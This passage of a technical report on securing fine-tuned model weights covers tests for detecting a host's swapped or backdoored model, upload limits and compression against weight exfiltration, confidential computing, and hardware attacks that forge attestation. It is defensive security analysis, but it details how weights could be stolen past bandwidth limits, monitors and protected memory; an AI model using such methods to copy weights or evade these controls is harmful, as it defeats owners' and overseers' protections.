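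Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, ask the same questions of the service and of a reference copy, several times each, and test whether the two sets of answers could have come from one model. They measure the distance between the sets as

D = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)]

Here y and y′ are two of the reference's answers to a question, and z and z′ are two of the service's answers to the same question. E means the average over all such pairs. The function k measures how alike two answers are, and the best choice turned out to be the number of positions at which both have the same token.

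Suppose answers are 50 tokens long. On average, two reference answers agree at 10 positions, two answers from the service agree at 14, and a reference answer and a service answer agree at 9. Then D = 10 + 14 − 2 × 9 = 6. If both sets came from the same model, all three averages would be about equal and D would be close to zero. (The published version also rescales k, which changes the units of D.) Chance produces some distance even between sets from the same model, so the researchers repeatedly drew two sets of answers from the reference and recorded D each time. They flagged a service only if its D was larger than nearly all of these values.

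The simulations used 25 questions with an average of 10 answers each, or 250 answers from each side. With a 5% risk of a false alarm, the test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning it typically detected a real change about three times in four. The changes were watermarks (hidden statistical patterns that mark text as machine-made) and coarser rounding of the weights. The test was much worse at telling 32-bit weights from 16-bit ones, a difference that few customers would mind.

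The test also detected fine-tuning, which matters more to an owner who fears replacement. Gao and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on 1,000 examples of code, then had it continue Wikipedia articles. After one pass through the examples, the test detected the change more than half the time. A host that replaced a heavily fine-tuned model with its public base would probably have little chance of hiding the swap.

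They then tested 31 commercial services run by nine companies in the summer of 2024. Each service offered one of four Llama models, and 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. All of Perplexity's services failed. Fireworks' version of Llama 3.1 8B passed on Wikipedia text but failed on coding and general instructions. Every Together AI service passed. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI and says he did the work at Stanford without sharing it with the company. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

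A failed test doesn't prove fraud. Hosts round weights to fewer bits (quantisation) to make a model run faster on cheaper hardware, and this alone can change its answers. A host may also add a watermark, make a mistake in the settings that control randomness, or reuse stored answers to similar questions. But some deviations were large. Perplexity's Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's version as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was, so customers received something substantially different even if the cause was innocent.

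### Newer tests and partial replacement

Later researchers have tried to make tests harder to evade and less sensitive to harmless differences. A dishonest host could recognise unusual test questions and send them to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) therefore avoids specially constructed questions. It compares each of the service's answers with many from a local copy of the genuine model and checks whether the service's answers fall evenly among them. *KBF* (2026) asks about facts at the edge of a model's knowledge and compares its most probable answers, which rounding changes less often. *AgentProv* (2026) tests AI agents, which may return an action instead of text, by examining which tools the model chooses.

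*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the original test to three unofficial resellers of well-known models. At one reseller, the models sold as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 differed from OpenAI's on mathematics and science questions. According to the paper, passing the test doesn't certify a service, because the test covers only the questions asked.

A host that replaces only some answers is much harder to catch. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, studied services that send a tenth of requests to another model. It first recalibrated the older distance and rank tests to tolerate the settings honest hosts commonly use. In the main comparison, neither test then detected any of this replacement with 200 requests.

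Their own method runs the claimed model over each answer and measures how unexpected the answer is:

z = Σ(s − H) / √Σv

For each token, s is the surprise, which is large when the model gave that token a low probability. H is the average surprise under the model's own probabilities at that point, v is the variance, and the sums run over the whole answer. An honest host's settings tend to shift z for all the answers together, so the method first adjusts for this shift, then counts the answers whose z is still above 3. A few such answers are normal, but too many suggest that another model wrote them.

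The table shows how often the tests detected that a tenth of the answers had been replaced, again with 200 requests. Short answers had up to 30 tokens and ordinary ones up to 400.

| Model promised | Model substituted | Short answers | Ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from an outside provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 42% | 0% |
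| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B, a cheaper relative | 89% | 100% |

On 26 honest services, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. The previous version of the same model was the hardest substitute to detect. With ordinary answers, the test caught it 69% of the time when one provider ran it and never when the other did. A service's settings can evidently hide a replacement, and they can also make the original model look like a replacement.

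Most of these tests need a trusted reference, and *API-TAIL* needs the weights themselves. An owner that has kept a copy of its fine-tuned model can use them to test its host, but the owner's customers usually have no copy. They can compare current answers with ones they saved earlier, which may reveal a change but can't show that the model was originally the right one.

None of this offers much protection against a well-made backdoor. If an altered model misbehaves on one request in 10,000, a test with 200 ordinary requests has about a 2% chance of including one of them. If the trigger is a secret phrase, the chance is practically zero. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* suggests using hardware attestation to prove which model is running, but the host has to agree to install and use the hardware.

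## How much data a thief must move, and limits on outgoing traffic

Checks for replaced weights don't stop a thief from copying the originals. But the thief has to get the files out, and large files take time to move. Defenders can try to slow the transfer, detect it and cut it off.

### Transfer times

Suppose a thief can send out 1 MB per second, a slow rate for a data centre. Dividing the size of each file by this rate gives the following times:

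| File | Size | Time at 1 MB per second |
|---|---|---|
| Composer 2.5, at 8 bits per weight | about 1 TB | 11.6 days |
| Model with 70 billion weights, at 16 bits | 140 GB | 39 hours |
| Model with 8 billion weights, at 16 bits | 16 GB | 4.4 hours |
| Large adapter (rank 64, seven matrices per layer) | 336 MB | 5.6 minutes |
| Small adapter (rank 16, two matrices per layer) | 14 MB | 14 seconds |

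Hugging Face removed the intruder of July 2026 after about two and a half days. At 1 MB per second, a thief could have moved 216 GB in that time. That is enough for the whole 70-billion-weight model or about 15,000 small adapters, but less than a quarter of Composer 2.5.

If the defender cut the rate to a tenth, stealing the 70-billion-weight model would take 16 days, which gives investigators a fair chance of finding the intruder. Stealing the small adapter would take 2 minutes and 20 seconds, so limits that delay the theft of a large model hardly protect an adapter. Merging the adapter into a public base doesn't help, since a thief can subtract the base to recover it. Owners who fine-tune all the weights benefit more from the limits.

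### Limits on outgoing traffic

Greenblatt (2024), in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, proposed capping the total amount of data that a company's model servers may send out. Most secrets, such as emails and source code, are small enough to fit under any practical cap, but the weights of a leading model are enormous. Because the text the model writes for customers is compact, the cap could be set low enough that even an intruder who fully controlled the servers could not get the whole model out in a useful time.

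According to a reply under *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, upload limits assume that a model's weights and its normal outgoing traffic are of comparable size. This seems about right for a very large service. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) consider a model of 1.8 trillion weights, or 3.6 TB, with 100 million daily users who each receive ten pages of text. Ten pages are about 30 KB, so the service sends out 3 TB a day. Stealing the weights would therefore mean sending out more data than the service's entire text traffic for a day.

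The assumption fails for an adapter. A 14 MB adapter is as large as one day's text for about 470 of those users. To make stealing it take 24 hours, a host would have to limit all outgoing traffic to 162 bytes, or about 27 English words, per second, which is hardly enough to serve one customer of a fast model.

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* disclosed "preliminary" limits on outgoing bandwidth from the environments that hold the company's model weights. If unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft, its security systems can block the traffic. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time, until a thief would find it very difficult to extract the weights before being detected. The work also required the company to find out what data was leaving its systems and why. In its full report, Anthropic conceded that the first version of its new safeguards, which included the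 limits, would almost certainly not be perfect.

In February 2026, Anthropic listed limits on outgoing traffic first among ten notable controls on weights. Several of the others work regardless of file size, so they would protect an adapter better. A second employee must approve access to weights. Technical rules prevent anyone from writing weights to storage outside the company's perimeter, and sensitive systems reject valid credentials if the request comes from an unapproved network. Anthropic designed the programme to defend against criminals and corporate spies, and says it does not cover capable state attackers or insiders with lasting access to the weights.

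The limits were still in place in August, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the document of that name. But Anthropic had redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without saying which six, so outsiders can't tell how well the limits work. None of these accounts gives the limit itself. It is also unclear whether customers' fine-tuned models get the same protection. In February, the most capable model customers could fine-tune was Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic did not consider strong enough to need its higher security tier.

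The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026) goes further and proposes keeping weights in enclaves whose outgoing bandwidth is physically limited, so that the limit holds even if every other defence fails. Larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted physical media. According to the draft, this might make it infeasible to train one model at several sites. Cursor could hardly have trained Composer 2 under such a rule, because it sent out a few gigabytes of weight changes after every training step.

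### Alarms and decoys

An alarm on unusual reads compares each request for a weight file with the normal pattern. A model server usually reads one model's files when it starts, from a known machine. A credential used to open many customers' models in an hour would be unusual, as would an evaluation job that reads a model it isn't testing. Brown and colleagues point out that model servers are easier to monitor than most computers because they do one predictable task, although their workload varies enough to hide some malicious activity. Adapters are probably harder to monitor than complete models, since a host that serves many of them from shared GPUs loads them constantly.

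Decoys avoid most false alarms. A decoy is a file or credential that no legitimate program uses, so anyone who touches it is probably an intruder. A host could store a fake adapter under an attractive name, or place a fake access token among real ones, and raise an alarm when somebody opens the file or tries the token. The host would have to exempt its own backup and scanning programs from the alarm.

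The intruders at Hugging Face and Cursor in 2026 both collected credentials, and a decoy credential might have exposed either intruder when they first tried to use it. But a thief who has the right credential for a model can download it without encountering a decoy. A decoy file also needs a believable name and creation date, because intruders may see these first, as they did at Fireworks.

A thief can transfer an adapter out in less time than a person needs to read the alert, so for small files an alarm will usually come too late to prevent the theft. It still lets the owner revoke credentials the same day and preserve checkpoints for later comparison, instead of learning of the loss weeks afterwards. To prevent the theft, the storage system has to require approval before it releases the file.

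### Compressing a stolen model

Limits on traffic give less protection if the thief can shrink the model first. Companies already compress weights to run models more cheaply, typically by a factor of two to four. They can't go much further, because the compressed model has to answer quickly. A thief can compress the weights further, because they need to be unpacked only once, after they arrive, and more training can then repair the damage from compression. Brown and colleagues tested how much more compression this allows.

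Their method cuts the weights into small groups and replaces each group with the most similar entry in a table of typical groups. The file stores only the number of the entry. If a group has eight weights and the table has 256 entries, the number takes 8 bits, or one bit per weight instead of 16. The table adds a little to the size. The method then compresses the remaining errors in the same way, up to four times.

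They tried this on two small public models and measured the results with MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, on which guessing scores about 25%. AQLM, in the last column, is an advanced method for ordinary compression.

| Model and original score | Bits per weight | Reduction in size | Score after retraining | Score with AQLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B, 56.5% | 2.03 | 8 times | 55.5% | 50.7% |
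| | 1.15 | 14 times | 54.9% | 23.5% |
| | 0.58 | 28 times | 48.4% | 24.1% |
| Qwen2-7B, 70.5% | 3.01 | 5 times | 65.5% | 65.6% |
| | 2.26 | 7 times | 61.2% | 60.3% |
| | 1.5 | 11 times | 48.5% | 34.0% |

The smaller model needed 1 billion tokens of retraining, about 0.01% of what its developer had used to train it. Retraining random weights in the same way produced a model that did no better than chance, so the knowledge must have come from the compressed weights.

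These results support a more modest claim than the one in the paper's summary, which mentions compression of 16 to 100 times "with minimal trade-offs". The smaller model lost only 1.6 points when compressed 14 times, but the probability it gave to the correct next word fragment fell by about a third on average, so it probably wrote noticeably worse than its test score suggests. The larger model lost 9 points when compressed just 7 times, though it had only a twentieth as much retraining and might have recovered further with more.

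The upper end of the range comes from Llama-3-70B, which Brown and colleagues suggest might compress to 0.1 bits per weight. Its 70 billion weights would then take up 7 billion bits, or about 0.9 GB, which is 160 times smaller than the original. At 1 MB per second, transferring them would take 15 minutes instead of 39 hours.

It is doubtful that such a file would hold a working model. The researchers measured only the average squared difference between the original and compressed weights, and did not test whether the restored model could answer questions. Information theory gives a reason for caution. If the weights were independent random numbers with a bell-shaped distribution, the smallest possible error at R bits per weight would be

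D = σ² × 2^(−2R)

where σ² is the variance of the weights, which is also the error left if the thief keeps nothing but their average. At R = 0.1, D is 87% of σ², so the compressed file would preserve very little. Real weights contain patterns and can do better than this, but they would need to be extremely repetitive. A low error may also just mean that the weights themselves are small, as they often are in large models. In the paper's tests on Pythia-70m, a very small model, quality began to fall sharply at 0.5 to 0.6 bits per weight.

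### The estimated time saved

Brown and colleagues carried out the compression on real models, but they only modelled the theft. They assume that the intruder already controls a server holding unencrypted weights and can move a limited amount of data each day without being obvious. The time in days is then

T = M × c / D

where M is the size of the model, c is the fraction that remains after compression, and D here is the amount the thief can move per day. They take c to be 1/32, or half a bit per weight, and assume a 0.1% chance of detection each day. The amount a thief can move depends on what the service normally sends, since images and sound take up far more bandwidth than text. With the paper's highest values for the thief's access, the formula gives these results for the 3.6 TB model:

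| What customers receive | Data moved per day | Time without compression | Time with compression | Chance of escaping detection, without and with compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.6 GB | 6,000 days | 188 days | 0.2%, 83% |
| Text and images | 31 GB | 118 days | 3.7 days | 89%, 99.6% |
| Text, images and voice | 607 GB | 5.9 days | 4.4 hours | 99.4%, over 99.9% |

Compression helps a thief most on a text-only service, where it makes an otherwise hopeless theft possible in about six months. If the service also sends sound, the thief would probably succeed without compression.

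These figures are only as reliable as the assumptions behind them. The nearest compression rate tested, 0.58 bits, lowered the small model's score by 8 points. The assumed chance of detection is very low, and it stays the same however much data the thief moves. The calculation also leaves out the computing needed to compress the weights on the victim's machines, which might reveal the thief. The study still gives defenders a reason to base limits on a model's compressed size rather than its file size on disk. It changes little for adapters, which are already small enough to move without compression.

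### Defences against a compressed or gradual theft

Brown and colleagues also evaluated three defences that alter the weights.

One defense trains the model further with a penalty that makes its weights less alike, and so harder to compress. Training a 1.5-billion-weight model this way on 100 million tokens increased its compressed size by only 3% to 10%. For text and images, this would lengthen the theft from 3.7 days to about 4.

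Another defence regularly rearranges the weights without changing the model's answers, so that pieces copied at different times don't fit together. The researchers found that an attacker could undo this fairly easily for a single layer, but that restoring a complete model at once was much harder. Adding noise made the reversal less accurate, but it lowered the model's MMLU score by 6%, and a skilled attacker could filter the noise out. The defence doesn't help against a thief who copies a whole adapter in seconds, because the copied pieces still fit together.

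They preferred a planted fingerprint, a faint pattern in the weights that records when and where a copy was stored. Adding it to one layer took a tenth of a second, and they could still read it without error after fine-tuning on 1.2 million tokens. The fingerprint helps an owner trace a theft but doesn't prevent one. They didn't test it against deliberate attempts to remove it, and they report no test of whether it survives their own compression, which would disturb the weights much more than light fine-tuning.

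Other researchers have tried to check the traffic itself. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) rerun customers' requests on a trusted machine and look for answers the model should not have produced. They estimate that this slows a thief who hides the weights in answers by a factor of more than 200, so stealing a 1 TB model would take over 200 days instead of one. At that speed, stealing a 14 MB adapter would still take only about four minutes.

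The check also has to tolerate harmless errors, because small rounding differences between GPUs change some answers. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, found that the 2025 check flagged nearly all normal traffic if it raised an alarm at the first suspicious fragment. Their test combines weak evidence from many answers and keeps the overall risk of a false alarm below 1%. It caught a simpler form of the attack on all four models tested, typically within 6 to 14 answers. A better-informed attacker who leaked a few hundredths of a bit per token sometimes escaped detection for all 250 answers in the trial. They conclude that such a leak may be too slow to steal a large model but could still carry small secrets.

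Anthropic reported in October 2026 that it had built a prototype to check whether answers in its live service come from a specific set of weights. It also plans to run some models in isolated environments soon, although in May it had doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years.

A defender can also compress legitimate traffic and then lower the limit. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) compressed chatbot conversations to 9% of their original size with adapters trained on the topic, and to 18% without them. In a more extreme scheme, a strong model sends only ten yes-or-no answers to a weaker model, which writes the reply. On harder tests, this let the weaker model solve only 7% to 38% of the problems that it had got wrong and the stronger model could solve, so few customers would accept it as a substitute. The paper argues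 that text is generally easier to compress than weights, which favours the defender, but it cites the work on compressing weights as a reason for caution.

An adapter is much larger than a password but much smaller than a complete model, so its safety depends on how busy the service is. At 0.03 bits per token, moving a 14 MB adapter out would take about 3.7 billion tokens of answers. A service with half a million users who each receive ten pages a day produces that many in about a day, while one with 500 users would need about three years. A small private service could protect even an adapter this way if the thief has no other route out.

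## Encrypting weights while they are in use

Traffic limits do little to protect an adapter that a thief can transfer in seconds, so its owner has to keep intruders from reading it. Ordinary encryption does this while the file is in storage or in transit to the host, but not while the model runs.

### RAND's five levels of security

RAND (2024), a US research organisation, interviewed 32 experts for *Securing AI Model Weights* and listed 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories. They range from unpatched software and exposed passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. Strong protection against one category doesn't make up for a gap in another, since a thief needs only one way in. The framework then defines five levels of security by the attackers each should stop:

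| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encrypted storage, access logs, multifactor login |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | A key management system, weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, corporate spies and insiders | Machines that no other organisation uses, no third-party access to weights |
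| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Confidential computing, limits on outgoing data built into the hardware |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights in a completely isolated network or in special tamperproof devices |

A company that rents a host's ordinary service could plausibly reach SL2. Standard cloud providers' data centres meet SL2's physical requirements, and the rest is mostly careful practice by the company and its host. But SL2 doesn't cover insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks at that level.

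SL3 rules out shared machines and bars any third-party service from accessing the weights. A host that decrypts a model to run it has that access, so renting dedicated machines would meet only the first requirement. SL3 also calls for a security team of at least two dozen people or 5% of the staff, whichever is larger, which few companies that fine-tune models could afford.

RAND wrote the framework for frontier models, the most capable of their time, and assumed that their weights fill terabytes, which makes them hard to copy unnoticed. Some of its measures don't suit smaller files. At SL3, for example, an approved researcher could take 1 GB of data a month out of the secure environment, enough for about 70 adapters of 14 MB. Confidential computing doesn't depend on file size, so an adapter's owner has good reason to consider it even without adopting the rest of SL4.

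### From encrypted file to running model

An ordinary server has to decrypt the weights to run them. Asad and Grunseid (2026) note in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that anyone who controls the operating system or the hypervisor (the program that divides a server into virtual machines) can then read them. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) write in *CloakLM* that weights are an unusually easy target because they stay in GPU memory, unchanged, for as long as the service runs. Serving software also arranges them in large blocks in a predictable order, so a raw copy of the memory is enough to rebuild the model.

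Confidential computing runs the model in memory that the hardware protects from the host. On a server with an Intel processor and NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, an owner can use it as follows:

1. The owner encrypts the weights, keeps the key and sends the encrypted file to the host.
2. The host starts a confidential virtual machine. The processor encrypts this machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never receives, and the GPU starts in a confidential mode of its own.
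3. The processor measures the software, which means that it computes a hash of everything loaded at the start. The GPU measures its own firmware.
4. Both chips sign reports of these measurements with keys that their manufacturers have certified. This is attestation.
5. The owner's key service checks the signatures and compares the measurements with those of the software the owner has approved. It also checks that the debugging functions, which would let the host look inside, are off.
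6. If everything matches, the key service sends the key over an encrypted connection that ends inside the virtual machine.
7. The software there decrypts the weights and passes them to the GPU over another encrypted connection. If the model needs several GPUs, the hardware also encrypts the traffic between them.

The GPU then computes on decrypted numbers. Asad and Grunseid say the weights are encrypted in GPU memory too, but they measured speed and took the security for granted. According to Jain and colleagues, NVIDIA's GPUs control which programs may read this memory but leave its contents unencrypted, because decrypting the weights for every calculation would take too long. Their account is more specific and probably right, and it fits RAND's 2024 warning that confidential computing on GPUs lacked protection against physical attack.

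The owner no longer has to trust the host's staff, operating system or hypervisor, but must still trust the chip manufacturers, their firmware and signing keys, and whoever guards the building. The owner must also trust the software inside the virtual machine, because attestation shows which program is running but not whether it is safe. An approved program with a bug, or with a function for exporting models, could still send the weights out. RAND therefore recommends that the machine run only audited code that can output nothing except the model's answers.

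Isolating each owner's adapter is hard on a shared service. A host that applies many customers' adapters to one copy of a base model holds them all in one program, and every owner has to rely on that program to keep them apart. An owner who doesn't want to rely on it has to pay for a separate virtual machine and GPU.

If the owners had held the keys and both training and serving had run this way, the Fireworks intruders of October 2026 would probably have found only encrypted weights in storage. The method would not have protected credentials that customers had given Fireworks for other systems. It also cannot protect training methods and similar knowledge, some of which a person can pass on in a short conversation. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, list 44 ways to steal such knowledge.

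### How much it slows a model down

Published slowdowns range from under 1% to more than 60%. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, 2025) and *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) tested NVIDIA's H100. *EnclaveX* (2026) tested the newer H200, and Asad and Grunseid tested the B200, a Blackwell GPU.

| Test | GPUs | Workload | Throughput lost |
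|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek | H100 | Answering queries | 4–8% |
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | One H100 | Answering queries while swapping models in and out of memory | 31–41% |
| *EnclaveX* | H200 | Answering queries | 35–63% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Model with 8 billion weights, unmodified software | 35–39% |
| | One B200 | Model with 120 billion weights | about 2% |
| | Four B200s | Model with 229 billion weights | about 1.5% |
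| | Eight B200s | The same model | about 3% |
| | Eight B200s | Training models with 41 and 43 billion weights | 10–13% |

(Martínez Ibarra and colleagues report that throughput was 45–70% higher without protection, which is the same as a loss of 31–41% with it.)

The slowdown depends less on the model's size than on how often the processor and the GPU communicate. Asad and Grunseid found that the calculations took almost no longer, but each command to the GPU took 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45 because it travels over an encrypted channel. They wrote a small test program that imitates a language model and sends about 181 commands each time it generates the next tokens. With protection on, each of these steps took 2.4 times as long. When the program recorded all the commands in advance and submitted them as one, the step took only 4% longer. Similar changes to real serving software cut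 the performance loss on a single GPU from more than a third to under 1%.

Larger batches of requests also help, because they spread the fixed delays over more work. Chrapek and *EnclaveX* both report smaller losses with larger batches and longer inputs. Encryption still slows training on several GPUs considerably, because the GPUs constantly exchange data and the hardware has to encrypt all of it.

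Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in low figures, though they say NVIDIA has reported similar ones. Their results probably show what a well-tuned service can achieve. A company that turns on confidential mode without changing its software should expect something closer to the higher figures. It may also need spare capacity, because in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026), the larger of two models reached its limit with fewer simultaneous requests when protection was on.

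The time needed to swap models matters to hosts that keep many rarely used models and load each one on demand. The encrypted connection to a GPU carries about 10 GB per second, so a full 16 GB model takes at least 1.6 seconds to load, while a 14 MB adapter takes about 1.4 milliseconds. Owners who use adapters should therefore avoid most of this delay, as long as the base model stays in memory.

Companies can already rent the necessary hardware. According to a timeline on the security blog Unmitigated Risk, the H100 shipped with confidential mode in 2023; Microsoft, Google and Amazon were all promoting confidential computing for AI by 2024; and Google announced protected clusters with H100s in May 2025. Meta uses the technology in Private Processing, its system for AI features in WhatsApp, to protect users' messages rather than the weights. Jain and colleagues write that most language models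 still run without this protection because it slows them down by roughly 10–20%.

### Attacks on protected memory

Confidential computing first became common on personal computers, where Intel's version protected at most 512 MB of memory. Server versions can protect up to a terabyte, but Intel and AMD gave up some safeguards to reach that size. The same data at the same address now always produces the same encrypted result, so someone who watches the memory traffic can recognise repeated values. The processor also can't detect when the encrypted data it reads back is an old version.

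In October 2025 several research teams exploited these weaknesses with interposers, small circuit boards that sit between a server's processor and its memory. The Hacker News (2025) reported that one of these attacks, Battering RAM, secretly redirects protected memory addresses to locations the attacker controls. It worked against Intel's and AMD's protection on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory.

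In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues extended such attacks to the newer DDR5 memory. They recovered the key that an Intel machine uses to authenticate its attestation reports, even though Intel's checks rated the machine as fully up to date. With this key they could sign a report stating that any software they chose was running under protection. They also presented an NVIDIA attestation from another computer as their own and ran AI programs on a GPU without protection.

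Forged attestation is worse for a model's owner than a leak from one server. A thief who had already copied the encrypted weights from a host's storage could buy a single machine and use it to forge attestation reports. The owner's key service would accept the reports as valid and send the key to the thief, who could then decrypt the weights elsewhere.

In *DDRop* (September 2026), De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues presented a cheaper device for DDR5 that makes the memory discard selected updates, so the processor keeps using old data. On Intel servers, they used it to switch on a protected virtual machine's debugging mode, which let the host read that machine's memory. They also gave a rogue virtual machine the measurements of a legitimate one, so the rogue machine passed attestation.

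Other attacks need no extra hardware. *Mior* (2026) interferes with the way an AMD processor sets up its protection at start-up. The host can then read and change protected memory and forge attestation. The attack succeeded in all 1,000 attempts on the one processor model tested, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026). *SKYFALL* recovers data that a protected virtual machine has left in an AMD processor's cache. In one test it obtained a disk-encryption key, and a key to model weights would be just as exposed. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how to extract, using only software, the secret that an older AMD processor uses to derive its attestation keys.

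The attacks differ in the access and money they require:

| Attack | Access needed | Cost of parts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM, October 2025 | Limited access to the server's motherboard | about $50 | Reading and changing protected memory |
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Physical access and control of the operating system | under $1,000 | Attestation keys on Intel; other signing keys on AMD |
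| DDRop, September 2026 | One brief visit, then control of the server's software | $159 | Reading protected memory and forging attestation on Intel; interference with protected machines on AMD |
| Mior, November 2026 | Control of the hypervisor and start-up firmware, and a device such as a graphics card | No special parts | Reading and changing protected memory and forging attestation on AMD |
| Skyfall, November 2026 | Control of the hypervisor | No special parts | Parts of a protected machine's data on AMD |

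Manufacturers treat physical attacks differently from software attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that interposer attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the same and adds that AMD will not provide countermeasures. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update. But AMD did produce fixes for Mior and Skyfall, dated 12 August. It planned to give server makers the remaining updates for Skyfall in November and for Mior in December, so some hosts are probably still exposed.

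This position makes sense if the danger is a remote intruder, who can't put a circuit board into a guarded server, but less so if the owner bought confidential computing for protection from the host itself. De Meulemeester and colleagues point out that a dishonest technician, a supplier who tampers with equipment in transit or a government with legal powers could get the brief access that DDRop requires.

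### Proving where a machine is

Since the chips can't be repaired soon, some researchers want attestation to show who controls the machine. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) proposes that the organisation running a data centre certify the unique identifier of each of its processors. The owner's key service then checks that the identifier in the attestation report matches a certified one. A thief's own machine would fail this check even if its reports were otherwise valid. In tests on Intel hardware, the check took about 5 milliseconds. Intel and AMD have comparable schemes, but each company's covers only its own processors.

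Such a certificate might also help against a weakness in the connection over which the owner sends the key. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes how researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that an attacker could divert a connection to a compromised machine after the client had checked a legitimate one. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the diversion. The flaw affects Meta's Private Processing and Edgeless Systems' Contrast.

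Certificates of this kind are only as reliable as the data centre's guards and staff, so they bring back some of the trust that confidential computing was supposed to remove. They may still suit the owner of a fine-tuned model. Many hosts rent their machines from a large cloud provider, and the owner can rely on that provider for physical security while keeping the weights from the host's employees and anyone who steals their passwords. An intruder would then need both control of the hypervisor and an unpatched flaw, whereas before a valid credential might have been enough.

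### Protecting only part of a model

Many phones, computers and older servers can protect the main processor's memory but not the GPU's. Running a whole model in protected memory is slow, so researchers have proposed putting only the most sensitive layers there and leaving the rest on the GPU. The owner hopes that the exposed layers will be useless to a thief without the protected ones.

*No Privacy Left Outside* (2023) tested such schemes with two kinds of attack: reproducing the model, and finding out whether particular records had been in its training data. The existing schemes were vulnerable to both.

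Fine-tuned models are especially vulnerable because the thief usually has the public base model. The thief can substitute the base model's layers for those they can't read, just as they can for files missing from a theft, and then improve the result by training it on answers from the real service.

Partial protection may achieve little. Suppose the owner of the 8-billion-weight model with a rank-16 adapter merges the adapter into the base and protects only the last four of the 32 layers. A thief can subtract the public base from the other 28 layers and recover the adapter's corrections to them, apart from rounding errors. Those corrections contain about 6 million of the adapter's 6.8 million weights, or 87.5%. To bring this down to 10%, the owner would have to protect 29 layers, which would take only slightly less time than protecting all 32.

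*No Privacy Left Outside* proposes dividing the model before training rather than afterwards. The owner leaves the public model unchanged, trains the private weights separately and keeps only the private weights in protected memory. A thief who subtracts the public model from the exposed part therefore gets only zeros. The paper reports better privacy with little loss of accuracy.

An unmerged adapter already has this form. In the example it contains 0.085% of the model's weights, so the protected part is tiny.

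Keeping the adapter in protected memory is not enough on its own, because a thief can work it out from the values going in and out. In each layer, the GPU sends a list of 4,096 numbers, x, to the protected memory and gets back the correction BAx. A thief who controls the GPU's software sees both. Each entry of BAx is a fixed weighted sum of the entries of x, so every token the model processes gives the thief another set of equations for the unknown weights. After 4,096 sufficiently different tokens, the thief can solve the equations for BA. That is about 3,000 words of text, which a busy service handles in seconds. Rounding errors would somewhat increase the number of tokens needed.

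The protected program could hide these values by adding random numbers to them before they reach the GPU and removing the effect afterwards. This works for matrix multiplication, because the program can calculate in advance what the random numbers will contribute. It doesn't work for the other steps, such as calculating how much each earlier word should influence the current one, so those would also have to run in protected memory. Data would then have to cross between the GPU and protected memory in all 32 layers for every token, which would cancel much of the time saved.

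Jain and colleagues' software works on GPUs without confidential mode. It scatters the weights around GPU memory and shuffles their order, so a raw copy is jumbled. It runs at nearly full speed, but they say it only makes theft harder and doesn't stop an attacker who controls the operating system. It is probably even weaker for fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning with a small adapter leaves most weights unchanged, so a thief with the public base model could compare each scattered piece with the original and put most of them back in order.

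With properly tuned software, a recent GPU can protect a whole model with an overhead of a few percent, so an owner whose host offers such machines has little reason to accept partial protection. Partial protection remains useful mainly for models that have to run on customers' own devices, where the customer also has plenty of time to inspect the GPU.

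## Showing from the weights that one model was copied from another

If a suspiciously similar model appears under someone else's name and its weights are available, an examiner can compare them directly with the original's. Two public disputes show how much such a comparison can prove. Both involved models that anyone could download, so the accusation was plagiarism rather than a break-in, but the same kinds of evidence would matter after a theft.

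### Llama3-V and the bamboo slips

At the end of May 2024, two Stanford undergraduates and a third researcher released Llama3-V, a model that answers questions about images. Within days, the Hugging Face user pzc163 accused them in *llama3-V project is stealing a lot of academic work...* of copying a model from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ModelBest.

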